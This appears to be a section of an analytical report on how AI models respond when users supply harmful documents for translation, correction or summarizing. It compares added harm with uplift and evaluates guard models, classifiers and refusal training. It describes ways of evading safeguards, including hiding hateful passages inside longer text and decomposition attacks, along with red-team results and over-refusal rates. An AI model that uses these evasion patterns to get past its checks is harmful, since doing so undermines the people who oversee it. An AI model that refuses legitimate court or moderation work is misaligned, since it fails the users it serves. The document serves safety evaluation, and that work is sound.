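Added harm compares the model's output with the supplied content alone. Uplift compares it with the best alternative open to the person, such as a free translation tool, a bilingual friend or another model. The same expression works for both:

*expected extra harm* = *P*(misuse) × [*P*(success with the answer) − *P*(success without it)] × *severity*

Added harm and uplift use different baselines for what a person has without the model. When we calculate added harm, we assume the person has only the document, whereas for uplift we assume they also have other tools and can use them on the model's answer.

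We can estimate this harm for the weapons document using invented numbers. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests comes from someone who wants to build the weapon and reads little English, and that a successful attack seriously injures 10 people. A million requests then include 100 from such builders. If the answers raise each builder's chance of success by one percentage point, we would expect one more successful attack and 10 more people seriously injured.

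Suppose also that a builder has a 1 percent chance of success with the document alone and a 5 percent chance with the document and a free translation tool.

| Request | Document alone: chance rises from 1% to | Extra people injured | With a translation tool: chance rises from 5% to | Extra people injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify it | 1.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Summarize it | 1.1% | 1 | 5.2% | 2 |
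| Translate it | 5.5% | 45 | 5.5% | 5 |
| Polish it | 1.2% | 2 | 6.0% | 10 |
| Correct its errors | 1.5% | 5 | 9.0% | 40 |
| Fill its gaps | 2.0% | 10 | 15.0% | 100 |
| Extend it | 1.3% | 3 | 8.0% | 30 |

Translation is the most harmful request when measured against the first baseline, but only the fifth most harmful against the second. The free tool can replace the model's translation, but it also makes the model's corrections more useful, because someone who can't read English can use the tool to translate the corrected text.

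The other two parts of the expression can matter more than the baseline. If one in 1,000 people who ask for the missing step is a builder, the figure for filling gaps rises from 100 to 1,000. If a successful attack would injure 10,000 people instead of 10, even the translation with the smaller effect would lead to 5,000 more injuries per million requests. That is a good reason to treat the most dangerous documents differently, even if the model does little more than a free tool would.

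The best alternative also varies by request. An uncensored model might supply a missing step that a translation tool can't. If a builder could reach 14 percent with an uncensored model, the safety-trained model's answer would add only one percentage point, or 10 injuries.

Uplift is usually the better measure for decisions about a single model, since nearly everyone who can use a chatbot can also use a free translation tool. But when several models can do the same task, measuring uplift can attribute the harm to none of them. Suppose only two services can translate a rare language. If one refused, the builder would use the other, so neither adds uplift, yet the builder would get no translation if both refused. Companies that set a common policy should therefore ask what people could do without any of their models.

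### Marginal risk and existing defences

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a fuller version of this comparison for models that anyone can download. They ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from existing technology or from models with restricted access. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
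2. Establish how much risk already exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps apply to a scammer who asks a model to translate a successful English phishing email into Dutch. Dutch people already receive phishing emails, and their email providers filter them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that filters can catch these emails whether a person or a model wrote them. The model adds risk if its Dutch is convincing enough to fool people who would have noticed a clumsy translation. Filter developers could respond by training their filters on translated scams. The expression in the last section leaves out this response because it treats the chance of success as fixed.

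Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. A common problem with claims about misuse risk is that the model may only duplicate an existing risk, for example by repeating biological information from Wikipedia.

Applying the framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, even though people had used Photoshop to make such images for years. This was because the models could produce images of specific people and users no longer needed much skill. A transformation can similarly make a task possible for people who had the material but not the ability to use it.

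In February 2024, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low. That was long before GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. They expected the added risk to change as models improved, so an old finding of low risk needs to be checked again.

Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks. Two requests could add the same small amount of harm, but the model might still have reason to help a court translator and refuse a request with no innocent use.

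### How a transformation adds harm

A transformation can change who can use a text, how well it works, or how many people it reaches. Two terms from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) are useful for describing these changes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without help.

Translation makes a text readable to more people. Chu and colleagues give the example of an English text on ways to bully people, which could cause harm in French-speaking communities once a model translates it. How much harm this adds depends on what the user does with the translation, which may have one new reader if it stays private or thousands if it is published.

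Clarifying a text can have the same effect as translating it, even for people who already speak its language, such as when a model rewrites an ambiguous sentence and picks the right meaning.

Correcting an error can turn useless instructions into dangerous ones. Bostrom counts only true information as an information hazard, so a wrong quantity in a weapons manual isn't one. When a model corrects the quantity, it becomes what Bostrom calls a data hazard, even if the model changes only one digit.

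Filling in a document's missing details matters most to people who couldn't do it themselves. An expert may need only the general idea, which the incomplete document already provides. For a beginner, the missing details may be the main obstacle, so the same answer can help a beginner much more than an expert.

Condensing many sources saves the user from searching them. Bostrom observes that someone who wants to do harm faces "a vast search task" because there are so many possible methods. He uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of pointing out the most promising ones, even if they are already public. Classification can therefore add harm too, despite the zeros in the table. Sorting 10,000 files by how workable their weapons instructions are could save a builder months, although labelling a single document as a weapons manual adds little. A moderator might ask for a similar sorting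 to decide which files to review first.

Adapting a text to an audience can make it easier to follow or more persuasive. A model could rewrite a specialist paper for beginners, or put extremist propaganda into the slang of a particular group of teenagers. Bostrom notes that a vivid account can provoke reactions that a dry account of the same event doesn't, which he calls an evocation hazard.

Finally, a model can produce many versions quickly. A scammer with one good phishing email could ask for 10,000 versions, each mentioning the recipient's employer. No single version would be much more harmful than the original, but together they could reach more victims. Kapoor and colleagues raise a similar concern that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police, even though the crime isn't new.

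Refusals can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that an attempt to hide an idea may suggest that it is valuable. If a model translates the weapons document but says it left out one paragraph as too dangerous, a builder learns which paragraph to put through another tool. But the court translator needs to know about any omission, so it may be better to translate the whole document or none of it.

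### Is it harmless because the user already has it?

The argument from availability is that a model can't add much harm by transforming a text the user already has. OpenAI uses this argument as part of its case for the transformation exception, and it is often right. For example, a person who reads English gains nothing dangerous when a model fixes the commas in an English manual.

Many people could download a technical paper that they couldn't follow, and a model's explanation might make it usable. The usual objection is that people can get this help elsewhere. That objection is strong for translation between major languages, because good free tools are easy to find. It is weaker when the user needs patient answers to questions about a difficult text, which a translation tool or search engine can't provide.

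A model also can't check where a text came from, so an attacker could ask it to correct a less careful model's draft or translate a stolen document. Defenders of the exception can correctly reply that a text's origin doesn't affect what the user could do with it alone, because the user already has it. But if a stolen document exists in only a few copies, a translation could help it spread to other people who would never have found the original.

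It would help if the model considered what its answer would add. A faithful translation contains the same instructions as the draft, and a technical correction improves them, whether the draft came from a website or another model. So a model can refuse the correction without knowing where the draft came from, although it can't tell whether the translation will spread secret information.

Small contributions can also add up. In the illustrative figures, translation leads to five extra injuries per million requests when builders have a free tool. At that rate, a service that handled a million such requests a day would contribute to about 1,800 injuries a year. One person can also collect small pieces of help over many requests, as in the decomposition attacks.

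If a free tool would have done equally well, even a million translations add no harm. Benefits also accumulate, so a service that refused all the translations would fail the moderators, journalists and courts among the other 999,900 senders. The fact that small harms can add up is a reason to estimate them carefully, especially when they are severe, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the benefits.

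### What do professional translators do?

Chu and colleagues believe that a model should refuse harmful material because a professional translator would. They cite the *Code of Ethics* of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI), which they say requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as material about producing weapons.

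IAPTI's code tells members not to "take part in practices that might favor actions" that are detrimental to the public interest, the law or the profession. It doesn't mention weapons, and it has no explicit rule about refusing a text because of its content. A member could reasonably conclude that translating a weapons manual for a suspicious client would break the code. Translating the same manual for a prosecutor would not favour harmful actions, so whether the rule applies depends on the likely use of the translation as well as on the text.

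IAPTI's code also makes it difficult to follow Chu and colleagues' recommendation to report harmful material, because members must keep clients' materials confidential unless disclosure becomes unavoidable.

Other professional codes vary. McDonough Dolmaya (2011), in *Moral ambiguity*, compared 17 codes from 15 countries and an international federation. All of them required confidentiality and competence, but they agreed on little else:

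| Rule | Codes that contain it |
|---|---|
| Keep clients' information confidential | 17 |
| Translate accurately | 12 |
| Refuse work that may serve illegal, immoral or similar purposes | 5 |
| Report such requests to the authorities or the association | 2 |

The five codes that require refusal all focus on what the client will use the translation for. Under one of them, from the association AGIT, translators must refuse only if they know for certain that the use is dishonest, and they need not ask clients about their motives. This resembles OpenAI's approach, in which a model refuses a user who reveals a harmful plan but doesn't question other users.

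The codes have changed since then. The Australian rules in the comparison, for example, predate AUSIT's *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012). Some newer codes include broad social aims. Under AITI's *Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct* (2013), Italian translators should work in the interests of peace, security and justice. The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2023) stresses the power translators have as intermediaries between people who couldn't otherwise communicate well. A translation can add harm because of that power, and courts need translations for the same reason.

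Professional codes set accuracy rules for translators who accept such work. The older Australian code required translators to convey even obvious untruths without changes or omissions. A British code barred members from knowingly mistranslating, even on a client's instructions, but also required them to tell clients about significant errors in the original. A human translator following that rule might point out a wrong quantity in a weapons manual, which OpenAI's rules suggest a model shouldn't do.

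The purpose of the work can also matter here. In training material quoted by McDonough Dolmaya, the American Translators Association says that translators might handle a text differently if it is evidence in a court case than if it is for a marketing campaign.

Human practice is therefore weak evidence for refusing every harmful document. It supports judging a document by its likely use. A human translator often has better evidence of that use than a model does, and may know the client's name, see the court order and hear how the client explains the job. McDonough Dolmaya adds that the codes are written as if translators are free to refuse, though they may not be in wartime. She discusses Inghilleri's work on interpreters at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp, where refusing harmful work could mean refusing what the state had made legal.

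### What the Mehanna case decided

Chu and colleagues also suggest that mishandling harmful material in an otherwise legitimate task can lead to prosecution. They cite Tarek Mehanna, an American convicted of terrorism offences after he translated material supporting al-Qaeda. His conviction doesn't establish that translating extremist material is a crime in itself.

The prosecution relied on two sets of activities. In 2004 Mehanna travelled to Yemen to look for a terrorist training camp but did not find one. From 2005 he translated Arabic texts and videos into English for a website whose members sympathized with al-Qaeda. The jury convicted him on four terrorism charges and three charges of making false statements or conspiring to do so, and the judge sentenced him to 210 months in prison.

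The judge at Mehanna's trial told the jury that someone who acts entirely independently of a terrorist organization doesn't break the law on material support, even if they advance its goals. To convict Mehanna for his translations, the jury had to find that he made them in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)* gives his supporters' view that no terrorist organization had requested or received the translations. It also notes that a video he subtitled was already public.

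In *United States v. Mehanna*, Selya (2013) explained that the evidence about Yemen was enough to support all four terrorism convictions. The translations served "only as an alternative basis" for conviction, so the appeal court didn't examine whether the evidence about them would have been sufficient. According to Lawfare, many observers had expected it to decide whether there was enough evidence of coordination. Because the jury gave no reasons, we can't be certain what part the translations played in its verdict.

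The ruling didn't declare the translations lawful either. The court upheld the trial judge's instructions, under which a translation can count as a service to a terrorist organization if the translator coordinates with it. It also rejected the defence's claim that the translator must be directly connected to the group. In *The First Circuit and the First Amendment*, Margulies (2013) argues that the opinion gives more guidance on free speech than other commentators had suggested.

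The legal question was different from how much harm a translation added. Under this law, an independent translation was not a crime even if it reached thousands of new readers, but a translation that added almost nothing could still count as a service to a terrorist group. People also translate such texts to study them, and scholars, publishers and translators who work on Islam and the Middle East submitted a brief in support of Mehanna's appeal.

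### Can graders measure what the model added?

Current graders usually score the harm of the whole answer. *StrongREJECT*, the judge used in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), is a small model that receives the user's instruction and the answer. It is prompted to imagine being a malicious user and rate how much the answer helps, from 1 to 5. A perfect translation of a weapons manual could score 5 even if the user had already read the original.

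The judge in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) decides whether the answer "materially enables the harmful goal". This is closer to measuring uplift, but the judge is told to score only the answer, so it can't account for what the user could already do. The scoring rules shown in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) give the highest score to an answer that fully carries out a policy-violating instruction. These rules are hard to apply to "translate this" because the instruction itself violates no policy.

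Groundedness scores measure how much of an answer comes from the supplied text, so they can miss harm the model adds. If a model corrects one wrong digit in a long manual, nearly all of the answer still comes from the user, and the score should stay close to the maximum. In the nine-task test by Chu and colleagues, harmful advice on spreading a passage's ideas to the public averaged 4.65 out of 5 for groundedness. The ideas came mostly from the passage, but the advice could help a user reach people the passage alone would not.

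To score added harm, a grader would have to rate how useful two texts are to someone with a harmful goal:

*added usefulness* = *usefulness of the answer* − *usefulness of the comparison text*

Experts would measure added harm by comparing the model's output with the supplied document, and uplift by comparing it with the output of a free tool or another available model. If they rate a faulty manual at 2 on a five-point scale and the model's corrected version at 4, the model has added two points of harm. If they rate the model's translation and a free tool's translation both at 2, the model has provided no uplift. The experts would need to rate the texts for a particular reader, since a French translation is useless to someone who reads only English. The scale may also be too coarse to register a one-digit change to the text.

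A grader could list every change a model makes to a harmful document's quantities, steps, order and clarity, then judge whether each one makes the instructions easier to carry out. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a similar check for a different purpose. In that check, a model compares an original answer with a modified one, identifies what changed, and verifies that only the intended quality improved.

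*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of advice for people facing human-rights abuses, suggests how to make these judgments easier to check. Its judge must identify the sentence it is assessing and explain how that sentence causes or avoids harm. The judge also receives background information that the tested model didn't have. A grader for transformations could likewise receive a description of the user's alternatives and have to identify the words that gave the user something new.

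Showing a grader the original and the model's output together can skew its harm ratings. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that models' verdicts on one item depend on the other items in the same prompt, and its tests include harm ratings. A translation might seem mild next to a very hateful original, or dangerous next to a harmless one. Graders should therefore rate each text separately before comparing them.

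Graders should be able to call two texts equally harmful, since that is often the correct judgment when comparing a faithful translation with its source. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), the instructions for ranking three outputs didn't allow ties among harmful ones. The paper's subtitle, "We are Not There Yet", is another reason to check model rankings against human judgments.

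Even a good grader only estimates what people could do with an answer. To measure it, researchers have to give people a task. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that language models didn't significantly improve access to information needed for biological attacks compared with the internet. Those results are now dated, and because they concern access to information, they don't show whether a model makes a document someone already has more usable.

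Researchers could study this question safely with instructions for assembling a harmless device, written in a language the participants can't read and containing a few errors. They could randomly give each participant the original, a free tool's translation, a model's faithful translation, or a model's corrected translation, and count how many in each group assemble the device. Comparing results for the faithful translation and the original would show how much the model's translation helps, and comparing the faithful translation with the free tool's would show how much more it helps than the tool. Comparing the model's two translations would show how much the corrections help.

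## What reduces harmful compliance, and at what cost?

Screening, further training and identity checks can all reduce harmful compliance, but how much legitimate work they block is much less certain. Most tests use openly harmful texts, completely ordinary ones, or both. They rarely include the court exhibits and quoted abuse that these measures are most likely to block by mistake.

### Asking the model to check first

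The simplest remedy is to tell the model to check supplied content for safety before working on it. This nearly eliminated harmful translations for five of the six older models that Chu and colleagues tested. But all the test passages were hateful, so a model that refused every text would have scored perfectly. A model that refuses whatever it judges harmful would also refuse many threats that a court needs translated.

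A check also fails if the model doesn't recognise the danger. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well three Claude models screen biological sequences, some of them toxins. The table shows how often each model refused to engage with a sequence.

| Model | Toxins refused (%) | Harmless sequences refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4 | 6.6 |

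Haiku 4.5 let every toxin through and objected to only one sequence, a harmless one that contained invalid characters. Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences, which would make it a poor assistant for a biologist. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but far fewer harmless sequences. The rate at which a check blocks harmless requests can therefore differ greatly between models, and a low rate on one model is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

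A better instruction might tell the model to consider what its answer would add, not just whether the text is harmful. For translation, Chu and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieve a professional code of conduct and then follow it, but they didn't test this. The model might refuse less often than they expect, because the codes that require translators to refuse work focus on how the translation is likely to be used.

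### Screening the user's text

A guard model can block a harmful document before the main model processes it. Chu and colleagues tested four guards on requests to translate 94 hate passages. They presented each passage alone, then among three harmless news texts. In a third condition, the guard read the mixed text in segments of up to 300 words.

The table shows the harmful response rate (%) for GPT-5.2 behind each guard.

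| Guard | Passage alone | Mixed text, read whole | Mixed text, read in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3 | 89.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | 75.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

All four guards caught nearly every passage on its own, but the Llama Guard versions missed most of them inside longer text. Checking the text in segments restored much of the lost detection, especially for Llama Guard 3. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 had similar results, while Llama 3 produced fewer harmful translations (50.0 percent with Llama Guard 2) because it refused some of the requests that the guard missed.

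OpenAI's Moderation API did far better on the mixed texts, but the comparison is biased in its favour. Chu and colleagues had used the same classifier to select the passages, so its perfect score on passages presented alone was almost guaranteed. This selection may also have made the passages easier for it to detect inside longer text.

*Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) tested 205 harmful prompts on three models that are now outdated. OpenAI's moderation model reduced GPT-4o mini's compliance with harmful translation requests from 91.8 to 28.6 percent, but its compliance with harmful classification requests only from 51.8 to 48.2 percent. Llama Guard 3 reduced Llama 3.1's compliance with harmful code requests from 39.2 to 5.9 percent, but with harmful translation requests only from 29.4 to 23.5 percent.

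The classification results are not necessarily a failure, because some of the test material came from collections of hateful and stereotyped statements, which moderators need models to label.

Reading in segments probably causes more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks a harmless document of *n* segments is:

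*P*(false block) = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the guard wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it would block about 40 percent of harmless 50-segment documents. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be quite different. Every document in the segment test by Chu and colleagues contained a hate passage, so the test didn't measure how often the guard blocks harmless documents.

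Splitting a text into segments also separates quotations from their context. If a newspaper article quotes a hateful speech at length and then condemns it, one segment may contain only the speech. The guard would then block an article that the model should translate.

### Screening the answer

A guard that checks outputs can let a moderator receive the label "weapons" but block a full translation of the same document. But an output can be hard to interpret without the request, so Anthropic developed an exchange classifier, which reads both.

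Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system that works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the main model's hidden states, scores each exchange while the model is writing. It costs almost nothing because the model has already computed those states.
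2. If the score is high, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. This happens for about 5.5 percent of traffic.

The system then combines the two scores:

*final score* = 0.55 × *probe score* + 0.45 × *classifier score*

The probe averages its scores over nearby words, so one alarming word is less likely to stop an answer. This should help with a news report that names a nerve agent without explaining how to make it.

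Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack this system and three others with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recorded a serious weakness when a single method got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
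| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The new design clearly uses much less computing power than the older one. The evidence in the last row that it is more robust is weaker, because it depends on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent doesn't seem to come from the new design, since the version of the older design in this comparison refused only 0.073 percent.

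A rate of 0.05 percent means 500 refusals per million requests, but these probably aren't spread evenly across users. If one request in 200 concerned the relevant sciences and all the refusals fell on those requests, scientists would have 10 percent of their requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the refusal rate for these requests should be measured separately.

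They don't report separate results for translating or summarizing supplied documents. An exchange classifier first judges the request alone, so it might block a moderator who pastes in a weapons manual for classification. Later it has both the manual and the answer, which are needed to judge how much harm the answer adds. But its training labels mark only whether the whole exchange is harmful. To judge what the model added, it would need training examples that contrast a faithful translation with one that corrects the manual's mistakes.

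### Training on the safety of the answer

OpenAI's safe-completions method rewards a model for being as helpful as possible within a safety policy. Yuan and colleagues tested it on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, then o3 with GPT-5 Thinking.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Overall safety on harmless and malicious prompts stayed similar, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered explanations and alternatives instead of only refusing.

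GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, and to malicious prompts 10 points more often. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the improvement.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the answers from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the other answer more helpful 30 percent.

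Unsafe answers also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Yuan and colleagues report results by the user's apparent intent and by subject, but not by whether the user supplied the text. The ChatGPT prompts may include requests for translations and summaries, but the results don't show how well the method works on them. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after introducing safe-completions, yet it processed more harmful passages than GPT-4 Turbo in the nine-task test. OpenAI may have intended some of this increase.

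The test in the policy behind the training is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, including by troubleshooting. This suits transformation tasks better than a rule based on the subject of the request. Correcting a weapons manual is troubleshooting, while translating a hateful post usually doesn't give anyone a new ability to cause harm.

But a partial answer works better for a question than for a translation request. A general overview may satisfy someone who asks how car thieves work, while a court that requests a translation of a thief's instructions needs every step, and an overview would misrepresent the evidence. Safe-completions can therefore replace a refusal with an incomplete document. In the example Yuan and colleagues publish, GPT-5's response at least includes an open statement of what it leaves out.

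*ALTSTEER* is more conservative. It keeps the model's existing decisions about what to refuse and only adds explanations and constructive alternatives to its refusals. The court translator would get a more informative refusal but still wouldn't get the translation.

### Training on harmful documents in ordinary tasks

Developers can also train a model on examples that pair a harmful document with a routine instruction and a refusal. *Cross-Task Defense* tested whether refusals learned on one task carry over to others. The table shows the percentage of harmful documents that Llama 2 still processed on the other four tasks after training on 500 refusal examples from one task.

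| Task used in training | Harmful documents processed in other tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Summarization | 38.0 |
| Translation | 54.3 |
| Sentiment analysis | 54.8 |
| Restoring capitals | 59.5 |
| Next sentence | 62.3 |

Training on summarization transferred best, although Llama 2 still processed more than a third of the harmful documents. That share rose to 46.3 percent with 2,000 examples. Spreading 500 examples over all five tasks worked better for restoring capital letters, where the share of harmful documents processed fell from 75 to 30 percent. The share of harmless documents summarized from a safety dataset fell modestly, from 93 to 87 percent.

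Jan and colleagues compared two sets of safety examples by adding each to the data they used to fine-tune three models for translation. One set contained only requests to write text, while the other covered text, code, translation and classification. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the models then carried out.

| Model and task | No safety examples | Text requests only | All four tasks |
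|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, translation | 91.8 | 57.1 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, classification | 91.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, translation | 8.2 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, classification | 42.9 | 25.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1, translation | 98.0 | 98.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1, classification | 91.0 | 52.7 | 0.0 |

This supports the idea that safety training should include the kinds of tasks people actually request. It doesn't show transfer to unseen tasks, because the broader set covered every task in the test.

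The broader examples made little difference to most models' performance on harmless requests. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which answered 82.8 percent of them after this training, compared with 95.2 percent without the safety examples. But these requests came from the same sources as the ordinary training data, such as a general English–French collection, so the results don't measure how often the models would refuse a witness statement or a quoted threat.

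Neither study taught models to respond differently to two tasks on the same harmful document. To follow OpenAI's rule, a model would need training examples in which it translates a document but declines to fill in its missing details. Training that pairs harmful documents only with refusals teaches a stricter rule than the one OpenAI published.

Commercial developers vary their safety data. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's model for businesses, describes rewriting safety examples in different forms and balancing refusals with examples of legitimate help. Cohere doesn't report the effect of these steps separately.

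Later training can also undo the benefit. When Jan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on harmless code, the share of harmful translation requests it carried out rose from 29.4 to 100 percent. A company that adapts a model for its own work should therefore retest it.

Training a model to refuse may also just move the work to another tool. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes translating unsafe text to teach a model when to refuse. Language models often refused to translate this text, so the team used a guard model to find the unsafe samples, about 5 percent of the data, and sent them to Google Cloud's conventional translation service.

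### Giving verified professionals more access

OpenAI launched a programme for security professionals in February 2026, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, it added tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work. By August, it was offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported at the time that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models.

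OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for a working demonstration of a published software vulnerability. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or offers defensive help, such as a tool that finds vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the model builds the demonstration. This is a single example chosen by OpenAI, so it does not show how many legitimate requests succeed only because the user is verified.

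According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI still blocks some requests from verified users, including requests to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems without permission. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* lists further conditions for the August models, including continuous monitoring and legally binding agreements. OpenAI also required hardware security keys from September 1, which should make it harder for an attacker to use a stolen account.

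Verifying users moves both kinds of error from the model to the admissions process. If OpenAI turns away an honest defender, that person keeps getting refusals, and if it admits an attacker, the attacker gets more help than an ordinary user would. These mistakes matter more when admission also brings early access to new models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI first launched the model to customers in its security programme.

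A similar arrangement could work for courts and human-rights archives. Adding one sentence about working for the court halved Llama 3.3's refusals on the Swiss passages it had trouble with, but anyone could type that sentence. If the provider had verified the court, there would be good reason to rely on that sentence.

### Hateful text and weapons instructions need different remedies

A guard's threshold should depend on how costly each mistake would be. If *F* is the cost of blocking a legitimate exchange and *M* is the cost of missing a harmful one, the guard should block when the probability of harm is above:

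*threshold* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.1 percent if a miss is 999 times as bad. A low threshold makes sense for a working weapons protocol, but applying it to insults would block a lot of moderation, journalism and court work to prevent much smaller harms.

Other features of a remedy can also suit one kind of harm and not the other:

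| Remedy | Hateful or threatening text | Weapons instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt quotation and criticism | Protects people who report or condemn abuse | Lets through instructions that still work |
| Add a warning or criticism | Can help when the model supplies the words, but distorts a translation | Leaves the method intact |
| Screen in segments | May cut a quotation off from its context | Loses little, because the steps are dangerous without the context |
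| Withhold specific details | Can make a threat look harmless | Removes much of the danger |
| Verify the user | Too much effort for most requests | Suits the few professionals who need the details |

The existing tests don't match this division well. Chu and colleagues tested segment screening only on hate, where losing the context does the most damage. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers only on weapons of mass destruction, so the low refusal rate may not hold if the same design is used to screen for hate.
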